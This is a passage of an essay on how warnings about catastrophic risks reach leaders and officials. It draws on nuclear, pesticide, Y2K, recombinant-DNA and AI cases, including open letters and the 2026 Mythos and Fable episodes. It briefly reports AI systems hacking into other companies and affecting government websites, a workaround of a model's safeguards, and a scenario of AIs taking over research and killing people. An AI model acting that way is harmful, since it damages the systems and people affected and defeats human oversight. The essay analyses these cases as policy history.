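| Peru hearing, 1981 | Government and university earth scientists | Over a year after the alarm became public | Found no support, but did not rule out an earthquake |
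| RHIC review, 1999 | Four physicists, including Wilczek | About three months after the letter | Claimed a comfortable margin, then withdrew the claim |
| Fukushima review, 2009 | The regulator's experts, with the operator present | No answer on the tsunami after 20 months | Approved the plant and left the question for later |
| Browning review, 1990 | A working group of the earthquake council | Five months after the request | Rejected the method and gave the odds |
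| LHC review, 2008 | Five physicists, four of them at CERN | Before the collider started | Found no conceivable threat |

The collider panels had the closest ties to the project they were judging. This is hard to avoid, because most people who understand such collisions work on them. Kent suggested that society should agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it should join the debate. Physicists would still do the calculations, but they would no longer choose the standard their own experiment had to meet. Ord and his colleagues proposed a second team to argue that the danger was real.

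Publishing the reasoning helped even when the panel was not independent. Kent could correct the Brookhaven review only because he could read it. The USGS council must now announce its meetings publicly, according to USGS's *National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC)*. A duty to publish should also cover corrections. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the version of the review that its authors had since revised.

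A deadline would have helped most in the Browning case, because the experts needed less than two weeks once someone told them to start. The EU's Scientific Panel can raise an alert about an AI model without waiting for a request, which removes one source of delay. For a question that needs years of research, a panel can set a date for the next decision and recommend what to do until then. Japan's regulator could have given TEPCO a date for finishing its tsunami study and required it to protect the generators in the meantime.

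## How a warning reaches a head of government, and why it can stall there

An expert panel usually examines a claim only after someone with authority asks it to. For the largest dangers, that person is often a president or prime minister, who has few technical staff and relies on people they already trust. A sponsor is someone the decision-maker trusts who brings them an outsider's warning, as Gordon MacDonald did for Rafe Pomerance on climate change.

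A sponsor with excellent judgement can still leave a leader ignorant of most real dangers. Suppose that in the earlier example of 10,000 submissions, 2 of the 10 genuine warnings and 100 of the worthless ones come from people who know a suitable adviser. The adviser passes on 90 per cent of the genuine ones and 10 per cent of the worthless ones. The leader then receives about 12 warnings, of which an average of 1.8 are genuine, a precision of 15 per cent. That is more than eight times the precision of the agency's first reader, so the leader would have good reason to trust the adviser. But eight of the ten genuine warnings never reached the adviser, because their senders didn't know a suitable adviser.

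A leader may also believe a warning and do nothing. Alexander George and Jane Holl called this the "warning-response gap" in 1996. *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* (Woocher, 2008) describes it as the central problem in preventing wars and other crises.

### How Szilard's warning reached Roosevelt

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. German chemists split uranium at the end of 1938, and within months Szilard and other physicists found that this releases enough particles to make a chain reaction plausible. Szilard, by then a refugee in New York, feared that Germany would build a bomb.

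In July 1939 Leo Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein. According to the encyclopedia article *Einstein–Szilard letter*, Einstein said he had not thought of a bomb. He dictated a letter to the Belgian ambassador, because the Belgian Congo had rich uranium mines. Szilard still needed a way to get American support for research. A friend, the economist Gustav Stolper, suggested that he approach Alexander Sachs, another economist, who had access to President Roosevelt.

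Sachs had already spoken to the president about uranium, but Enrico Fermi and George Pegram, physicists at Columbia University, had advised that a bomb was a remote prospect. Sachs agreed to deliver a letter if someone more eminent than Szilard signed it. Einstein was the obvious choice because he was famous and, according to the FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011), already knew the Roosevelts. But he had done no research on splitting uranium, and Fermi, who had, was more doubtful, so if the White House had trusted the warning because of Einstein's signature, it would have been right by luck.

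Einstein, Szilard and Sachs worked together on the letter to Roosevelt, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives. They warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. They also asked Roosevelt to choose someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, in effect a permanent sponsor. They suggested that this person could raise money for experiments from private donors, and did not ask for a large government programme.

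The letter was dated 2 August, but Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October, ten weeks later, because war had broken out in Europe. According to the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, Szilard and his colleagues saw the delay as a sign that the president was not taking the danger seriously.

At the meeting, Sachs quoted a scientist's hope that man would not use atomic power only for "blowing up his next door neighbor". According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt replied, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up." He then told his aide, General Edwin Watson, that this required action. Roosevelt could not have checked the physics, but he could sum up the danger Sachs described in one sentence.

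### The Uranium Committee

Eight days later, Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had set up a board to investigate uranium thoroughly (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). Its three members, none of them a nuclear physicist, were Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. Sachs would work with them.

When the board, known as the Uranium Committee, met Szilard and his colleagues on 21 October, the Army's representative doubted that a new weapon could decide a war. The physicists asked for $6,000, mostly for graphite, and the money arrived early in 1940. Szilard really wanted to pile up about 100 tonnes of graphite with 10 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide inside it and see whether a chain reaction started. He described this experiment to Briggs in a memorandum, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment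 in the Immediate Future* (Szilard, 1939), and admitted that nobody could predict whether it would work.

That uncertainty was a poor reason to wait. Suppose the experiment would have cost $100,000, and early knowledge of a German bomb was worth $1 billion to the United States. By the rule for inquiries, the experiment was worthwhile if it had more than about one chance in 10,000 of providing that knowledge. When Fermi achieved a chain reaction in December 1942, he used more than three times as much graphite as Szilard had estimated, so the first attempt might well have failed, but it would still have taught the physicists how much more they needed.

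Einstein and Sachs tried again in March 1940. On 5 April Roosevelt thanked Sachs and asked Watson to arrange another meeting, according to a copy of the reply in the UC San Diego Library. He wanted Briggs and "special representatives from the Army and Navy" to attend, and called this "the most practical method of continuing this research". Sachs had reached the president a second time, but Roosevelt sent the matter back to the people who had been slow with it.

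### The British report that stayed in a safe

Two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, made the warning much more precise. They worked at the University of Birmingham, where British officials kept them out of secret radar research because they had come from Austria and Germany. In March 1940 they calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, instead of the tonnes of ordinary uranium others had imagined, so an aeroplane could carry it.

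They gave their memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the Australian physicist who headed their department. He passed it to Henry Tizard, an influential government science adviser, and within weeks a committee of physicists, later known as MAUD, was studying the question. In July 1941 the committee concluded that Britain could have a bomb ready by the end of 1943.

The British sent the committee's papers to Briggs. When Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941, he found that Briggs had locked them in his safe without showing them to the other members of the Uranium Committee. At least one member had thought the project was mainly about power for submarines. Oliphant told them bluntly that it was about a bomb, then went to California to persuade Ernest Lawrence, one of the most respected physicists in America. Lawrence pressed the case with colleagues who advised Vannevar Bush, the head of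 wartime research, and Bush took it to Roosevelt on 9 October. The president approved a much larger effort, nearly two years after his meeting with Sachs.

| Step | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard persuades Einstein, July 1939 | One visit | Passed |
| Sachs takes the letter to Roosevelt | Ten weeks | Delayed, then passed |
| Roosevelt hands it to Briggs's committee | Eight days | Passed to people with little money or expertise |
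| The committee supports research | Four months to provide $6,000 | Stalled |
| Oliphant takes the Frisch-Peierls memorandum to Tizard | Weeks | Passed |
| Briggs receives the MAUD papers | Until Oliphant's visit | Stopped |
| Oliphant persuades Lawrence, and Bush tells Roosevelt | About six weeks | Passed |

The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that Einstein's letter was vital, because it led to the first committee and eventually to the bomb project. But the committee may also have caused delay, since anyone who asked could be told that the government was already dealing with the matter. Oliphant's importance is also uncertain, because Bush had seen a draft of the British findings in July and might have gone to Roosevelt that autumn anyway.

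Szilard's warning was only partly correct. A bomb was possible, but the Germans never built a working reactor. In 1945 he petitioned the president not to use the American bomb without first warning Japan.

### Why leaders believe a warning and still wait

Roosevelt's committee shows that a leader can respond quickly without doing much. Woocher looks for an explanation in people's psychological tendency to refuse a small, certain loss even when this exposes them to a much larger one that may never come. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion, and without it there is a 10 per cent chance of losing $20 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying, but many people would rather take the risk. A leader who buys it will also have to defend a visible expense, while the disaster might only happen under a successor.

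The size of a danger can have little effect on how people respond to it. In one set of experiments, people said they would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil as to save 200,000. If presidents respond the same way, an outsider gains little by claiming that a threat is a hundred times worse, and may persuade them more with a picture of one damaged town.

Woocher suggests that advisers present prevention as an investment with some immediate benefit, or stress what the government has already committed. He admits that this counters one bias with another, and that nobody has shown that such methods work reliably in practice. The same methods would also help a persuasive sponsor win support for a false warning.

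He doubts that more accurate forecasts or better channels will be enough. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once offered to help the CIA improve its analysis if one of its ten most senior people would spend a day in a workshop, but he never heard from the agency again.

### Silent Spring

Rachel Carson's warning reached President Kennedy mostly through the public. She was a marine biologist and bestselling author who had left a government job a decade earlier. In June 1962 *The New Yorker* began printing parts of her book *Silent Spring*, which warned that DDT and other long-lasting pesticides were killing wildlife and could harm people. At a press conference that August, a reporter asked Kennedy whether the government would look into these pesticides. He said it already was, and mentioned Carson's book.

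President Kennedy's science advisers had a panel study pesticides and published its report in May 1963. They credited Rachel Carson with making people aware that pesticides were poisonous, and said that the government should aim to eliminate long-lasting toxic ones. Chemical companies had spent heavily on attacking her, and the report helped her even before it changed any rule, because the president's own scientists were now backing a popular author in her dispute with the industry.

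Carson had made her warning easy to examine by ending her book with more than 50 pages of sources, which the panel could read. A best-seller with no evidence behind it might have reached the president just as quickly, since reporters ask presidents about whatever is in the news.

Kennedy's advisers agreed with Carson, but they had no power over the officials who would have to act. The response to their report stalled because the Department of Agriculture, which licensed pesticides, also promoted them to farmers. The government moved licensing to the new Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and the agency banned most uses of DDT in 1972, nine years after the report.

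### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Some programmers had warned about this for years. Their most useful sponsor was Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator from New York with no technical background. He had the Congressional Research Service study the problem, and sent its findings to President Clinton on 31 July 1996. Moynihan wrote that without quick action the computer "could become the curse of the age". He asked for one official to take charge across the government, and suggested that Clinton might turn to the military.

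Clinton appointed a coordinator, John Koskinen, in February 1998, 18 months after the letter. Some agencies had started long before, and the Social Security Administration had been working on its own programs since 1989. But the delay used up almost half the time between the letter and a fixed deadline.

American businesses and governments spent roughly $100 billion on repairs. On 1 January 2000 a military system for handling satellite images failed, but there was no widespread breakdown. A Senate committee called its final report "Crisis Averted". Sceptics replied that Italy and South Korea had started late and spent far less, yet also had few serious failures.

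The comparison with countries that started late is weaker than it looks, because they had less old software and could use corrected products and methods that others had already paid for. They could also concentrate on what mattered most. Anyone could confirm the fault was real by setting a test computer's clock forward and watching a program fail, and shops had already had trouble with credit cards that expired in "00". The dispute is about how much damage the faults would have done.

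Both sides could be right about different computers. Suppose it costs $100,000 to repair a system in advance. If a failure would cost $150,000, including the later repair, the advance repair is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above two-thirds. If the system runs a hospital and a failure would cost $10 million, a 1 per cent chance is enough to justify it. Much of the $100 billion probably went to systems that people could have fixed after they broke, but this does not make Moynihan's warning a false alarm.

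The quiet New Year may have hurt later warnings, since Woocher expects policymakers to overlook cases in which a warning led to successful prevention.

### Vance reads AI 2027

In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of AI systems taking over AI research. In one of its two endings, the AIs kill nearly everyone. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. In May, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked about a possible pause in AI development, Vance said he did not know, and worried that China would carry on if America stopped.

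Outsiders got a warning to the second-highest official in the country by publishing it online, but it had no visible effect on policy. The administration kept removing what it saw as barriers to AI and supported a ban on state AI laws.

A vivid scenario can also mislead a leader. Woocher cites research finding that people judge an event more likely once they have a detailed description of it, even though each added detail makes the exact story less probable. Reading *AI 2027* may have improved Vance's understanding of the danger, or only made it easier for him to imagine.

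Vance's tone was different a year later, after a White House briefing on Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find software flaws on its own. The Wall Street Journal report *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes a call he held in April with the heads of the largest AI companies. He was alarmed that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Voters knew these places, and the model already existed.

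### How Mythos reached the president

Anthropic was badly placed to deliver this warning itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, had accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Regulatory capture here means getting rules written to suit the company. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

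Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the sponsor. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that banks feared an outage that would stop them sending money. Bessent could judge that danger without being an expert on AI. On the day Anthropic disclosed Mythos, he and the head of the Federal Reserve met Wall Street leaders and urged them to use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. This was close to Woocher's advice, because the banks would get something useful at once.

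Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was a political strategist who had not usually dealt with AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that she was receptive to Bessent's concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. She and Bessent met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Trump adviser said the matter had gone to Wiles so that she could hear Amodei out and determine which parts were nonsense. Another official complained that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

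Officials drafted an executive order under which companies would share their most powerful models with the government up to 90 days before release. Bessent thought the work was too slow, and E&E News reports that he and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed about who was responsible for what.

On 21 May Trump called off the signing a few hours before it was due. Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One person who knew of the discussions said Trump "just hates regulation", so the calls may have given him reasons for something he already wanted to do. Trump said America was ahead of China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead". He saw the order as a certain harm now and weighed it against an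 attack that might never happen.

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order in a weaker form, so the warning did produce a response. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes a voluntary process that gives the government 30 days with a model before its public release, a third of the original time.

Senior officials then met almost daily through the summer to discuss safeguards, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. One called Mythos a "red flashing light", according to the summary in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). In July OpenAI's systems hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, which added to the officials' fears. The warning had convinced Trump's chief of staff and his Treasury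 secretary, but it did not convince Trump. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) quotes his posts of 14 September, in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

### The warning that took one day

A different warning got through in about 24 hours. Anthropic released a model called Fable on 9 June. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his team had found a way around its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that he raised it during a call about something else, and that the officials sent him straight to Bessent, who spoke to him the same day. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. On the evening of 12 June, after officials failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, the government imposed export controls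 that led the company to take Fable and Mythos offline.

Jassy's warning had several advantages over the one behind the executive order. It concerned a fault in one product, which others could try to reproduce. Bessent already believed such models were dangerous. The government could use a power it already had, and most of the burden fell on a company that many officials disliked. One person told Axios that Anthropic and the administration seemed to "speak in different languages" (*They screwed us*, 2026).

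The quick response left little time to assess how serious the fault was. By 1 July the government had lifted the controls, after Anthropic added safeguards. The added safeguards suggest there was something to fix, but not that taking the models offline was the best way to fix it. The same day, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported a specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own models were pure hype. The US centre that tests AI models could have measured how easily people could get round the safeguards, and how much dangerous help the models would then give them.

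### Why officials tired of AI executives

By the autumn the heads of AI companies were asking for more regulation and getting a poor reception. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes politicians in both parties who wished the executives would build safe products and talk less. Lawmakers complained that the executives promised prosperity and predicted doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary".

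Officials also complained that they heard too little. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published an account the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. AI companies say the government's process for reporting incidents is unclear.

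These complaints are compatible because officials had heard many general predictions they could not act on and were still waiting for a specific report they could use.

Some critics thought the predictions were self-serving. Vance doubted the companies' motives. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. Regulators also wondered whether the timing of some announcements was related to plans to sell shares to the public.

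A motive to exaggerate weakens a warning but does not refute it. Suppose a company that profits from alarm would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if a danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. Its warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by only 1.5. A company that expects to lose money by issuing a warning might still issue one 50 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 5 per cent if it were not. Its warning multiplies the odds by 10.

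It is hard to say which description fits the AI companies. Alarm may bring them attention and rules that burden smaller rivals. It has also cost them goodwill in Washington, and Anthropic had to take two models offline. Jassy's incentives were mixed too. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, which gave him a reason to keep quiet, but it also competes in AI. He told Bessent he was worried about every leading company's models, which would be an odd thing to say if he were trying to hurt a single rival.

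### Who gets heard

Anyone who ignores Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should be just as wary of reassurance from people with their own interests at stake. Zuckerberg and Musk ran companies that the May order would have affected. Sacks had advised Trump while remaining a partner in a venture-capital firm, according to an article on the site of the White House Correspondents' Association (2026). Their objections to the order could still have been correct, and the industry had good reason to ask why the Treasury should lead on software flaws, which was unclear.

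Access to Trump mattered more than opinion within his movement when he backed off an AI executive order. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, points out that much of the movement favoured regulating AI. Those supporters could not phone him the night before the signing. The historical cases are a little more encouraging, because Szilard, Frisch and Peierls were refugees with no political standing, yet their warnings got through. Even so, each was an accomplished physicist with indirect connections to people in government. Carson is the clearest exception, but she already had a large readership.

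A commercial sponsor also chooses which dangers to bring to a leader. Bessent took up threats to banks, and banks had a strong reason to bring them to him. Nobody with his access had a similar reason to raise a warning about harm that would fall on the public in 20 years, or on people abroad. A leader could partly correct for this by asking a trusted adviser to look for warnings from people without contacts, and by having someone independent test any claim made by a company with a stake in the matter.

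Congress is another route, but a slow one. Senator Mark Warner said in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). If he is right, legislators will act after a near miss or a disaster but not on a forecast, even one with a credible backer.

A warning can also stall when its sponsor leaves. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Wiles, who had coordinated the government's work on AI for eight months, is no longer chief of staff. By then Trump had created a "super intelligence" task force, which must reconcile a bitterly divided cabinet, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. The task force is helping to develop a process for reporting AI incidents, which would give people somewhere to send a warning after the officials they know have left.

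## Open letters, petitions and the duty to answer

People who don't know anyone close to a president can still get officials' attention by collecting so many signatures, or such famous ones, that ignoring them becomes awkward. They can also use a procedure that requires an agency to reply.

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

By the spring of 1945 the scientists at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the American bomb project, had finished most of their work and had time to worry about how the government would use the bomb. But they were outside the small group advising President Truman on whether and how to use it.

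Seven scientists, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote *The Franck Report* in June 1945 (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). It argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The scientists also wanted an international agreement to ration uranium ore. Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that they insisted on controls to back up any such agreement, since no country could stake its existence on trust in other countries' signatures.

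Franck took the report to Washington for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, added a note criticising it for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. His Interim Committee, which handled policy on the bomb, had already recommended using it without warning.

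The committee's Scientific Panel, four physicists including Compton, then considered the alternatives. Its *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) rejected a demonstration because the physicists could think of none likely to end the war. They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised. On 21 June the committee agreed with the panel, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme.

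Leo Szilard, who had helped write the Franck Report, next collected signatures for a petition to President Truman. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), the first version, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in that phase of the war. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), a later and milder version, accepted their use if Japan refused to surrender after learning the peace terms in detail. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed the later version on 17 July. It went up through the Army, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, kept it until 1 August. Truman was in Germany that day and probably never saw the petition, and the Army bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

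### The Berg letter

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Scientists who heard about the work at a conference that summer asked two of the conference chairs to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* quotes their warning that such molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off one of his experiments after a colleague objected that it might be dangerous.

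Berg met seven other scientists at MIT in April 1974, and *Science* published their open letter in July. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked colleagues to suspend two kinds of experiment, those involving animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

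Many scientists protested the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding.

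Berg and his colleagues had asked for a pause that any laboratory head could begin the next morning, and they had said roughly when it would end. Most of the people who had to stop were the signers and others in a small field. The NIH could withhold grants from anyone who refused. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the meeting's published statement, points out that the new techniques had no practical application yet, so the pause cost no company any sales.

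The Chicago scientists had none of these advantages. They were asking a president to overrule his advisers during a war, and the Army already had the bomb. Secrecy also prevented them from appealing to the public.

The outcome of each appeal is weak evidence of whether its warning was true. Franck's committee was right about the arms race, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The experiments that worried Berg turned out to be much less dangerous than many had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s. Berg's successful letter may therefore have been a false alarm, though a reasonable one, because checking required only a seven-month pause in a few lines of research.

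### Three open letters about AI

Since 2023 three open letters have attracted most of the attention given to warnings about advanced AI.

| Letter | Who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | More than 1,100 people at first and over 30,000 within six months, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak | Laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, or governments should make them |
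| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | More than 700 people at first and over 134,000 later, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon | Governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it |

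#### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, organised the first letter. Like Berg's, it asked a small group to stop one kind of work for a fixed time. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stresses that other AI research could continue. But Fortune (2023) pointed out that the signers wanted a "verifiable" pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it. Most signers also had no control over the training runs they wanted to stop, and a company that paused alone would have fallen behind its rivals. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

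The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the institute's own letter with starting "the global conversation about AI risk". There is some evidence of an effect in Europe. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act called for a world summit on powerful AI. They mentioned the letter, rejected some of its more alarming claims and agreed that the subject needed urgent political attention.

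The European Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the letter, however, so the letter did not give Europe the idea of regulating AI. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 just over a week before the letter, which gave politicians who tried the model or read about it another reason to worry.

#### The one-sentence statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was a single sentence. The organisers wanted to make it easier to discuss the most severe dangers and to show experts how many others shared their concern. Brevity suited that purpose because each added demand would have given someone a reason not to sign. But the statement proposed no specific measures, so an official who agreed with it would still not have known what to do next.

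Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded within days that his government was looking at the question very carefully. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, read the sentence aloud in her annual address. Britain held an AI safety summit that November, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

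The statement clearly supplied von der Leyen's words, but it is much harder to say whether it brought about the summit. Sunak was already paying attention to AI. Six days before the statement appeared, he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all three of whom went on to sign it.

#### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute sought a wider range of signers for a petition to ban superintelligence. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signers. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. One of the laureates, Frank Wilczek, had helped judge Brookhaven's collider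 safe in 1999. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the institute's earlier call for a pause.

Five months later, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which quotes both of the institute's letters in its opening findings. But the bill would halt the construction of AI data centres, which neither letter had requested, until Congress passed laws on AI product safety, jobs, electricity bills and union labour. Sanders had taken the signatures as support for a broader programme of his own. The Senate referred the bill to a committee.

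His next proposal was much closer to what the signers wanted. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development. It does not mention the letters. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead cited the AI companies' own promises to stop if their models became too dangerous, and recent incidents in which AI systems hacked into other companies, which were more concrete evidence than a list of names.

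### What a long list of names is worth

Anyone can type a famous name into a web form, and the pause letter carried some forged signatures when it first appeared. The Future of Life Institute now checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names. Even when these checks establish that the signers are real, the signers may not have formed their opinions independently.

Suppose every signer has an estimate of how dangerous AI is. The signers have read many of the same papers, so the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of 0.1. The average of n such estimates is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

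n / [1 + 0.1(n − 1)].

The result is 9.2 for 100 signers, 9.9 for 1,100 and just under 10 for 30,000. Names after the first hundred add almost nothing to what an official knows about the danger, even if they all belong to experts.

A list of signatures also leaves out everyone who read the letter and refused to sign. A survey can also record their views. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Most of the researchers they contacted did not reply, so the survey has a selection problem too, but it at least counted people who thought the risk was negligible. The Chicago laboratory had polled its scientists about the bomb in July 1945. Of the 150 who answered, 19 opposed any military use of it in the war, while 69 wanted a "military demonstration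 in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. Szilard's list could not have shown this range of opinion, but the poll was ambiguous, because a military demonstration could have meant bombing a city.

Another objection is that some signers had something to gain. Musk registered an AI company, xAI, in the same month as the pause letter, and a pause would have given him time to catch up. The executives who signed the extinction statement were selling the technology they described, and talk of its power might have impressed investors. Hinton, by contrast, had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. An official can reasonably give more weight to signers like him, and could ask organisers to publish each signer's financial interests beside their name.

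Organisers can reply that a letter doesn't have to prove anything. A screener who judges warnings by their senders may dismiss a lone researcher who talks about human extinction, but two of the most respected researchers in the field and the heads of three leading companies are harder to dismiss. A modest inquiry is justified even if the warning is unlikely to be right. The signatures are a good reason to commission that inquiry, but its results should carry more weight than they do.

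The signers' expertise also matters. The Scientific Panel's remark in 1945 applies to AI researchers, who may understand how a model works but not how a treaty would. An official learns nothing from Prince Harry's signature about whether anyone can control a superintelligent machine. But the 2025 statement has two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, and the signature of a celebrity or a retired admiral counts toward public support as much as anyone else's.

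A proper poll measures public support better than a count of 134,000 volunteer signatures. The institute published one with the statement, in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who liked the current lack of regulation, which is a much looser test of opposition.

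### Official promises to reply

In September 2011 the White House opened a website called We the People, where anyone could start a petition. The Obama administration promised an official response to any that gathered 5,000 signatures in 30 days. So many did that it raised the threshold to 25,000 within weeks, and then to 100,000 in January 2013.

That month the White House answered a petition asking it to build a Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. An official said that it would cost more than $850 quadrillion and that the administration did not support blowing up planets. A more practical petition asked for the right to unlock mobile phones so that owners could switch networks. The administration agreed, and Congress changed the law in 2014.

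The threshold for a White House response measured popularity, so a chemist with good evidence about an obscure solvent would have had to find more than 3,300 supporters a day. The promise to respond also had no legal force. The Trump administration answered few petitions, and the petition site disappeared when President Biden took office in 2021. Britain's similar system has lasted longer. The government responds to petitions with 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers debating those with 100,000.

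Outsiders have a much stronger right under section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals. Anyone can petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate a chemical, without collecting signatures. The agency has 90 days to grant or deny the petition, and it must publish its reasons for a denial. If it denies the petition or misses the deadline, the petitioner can sue, and a judge weighs the evidence afresh.

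The deadline is valuable. In 1999 campaigners asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars under a different law, which set no deadline for an answer. The agency took almost four years to refuse, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that its reasons were inadequate. By contrast, when three Native American tribes petitioned under section 21 in August 2023 about 6PPD, a tyre chemical that turns into a poison for salmon, the EPA agreed about three months later to start work on a rule. The tribes also had strong laboratory evidence, and their petition concerned only one use of one chemical.

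### Ten years of the fluoride petition

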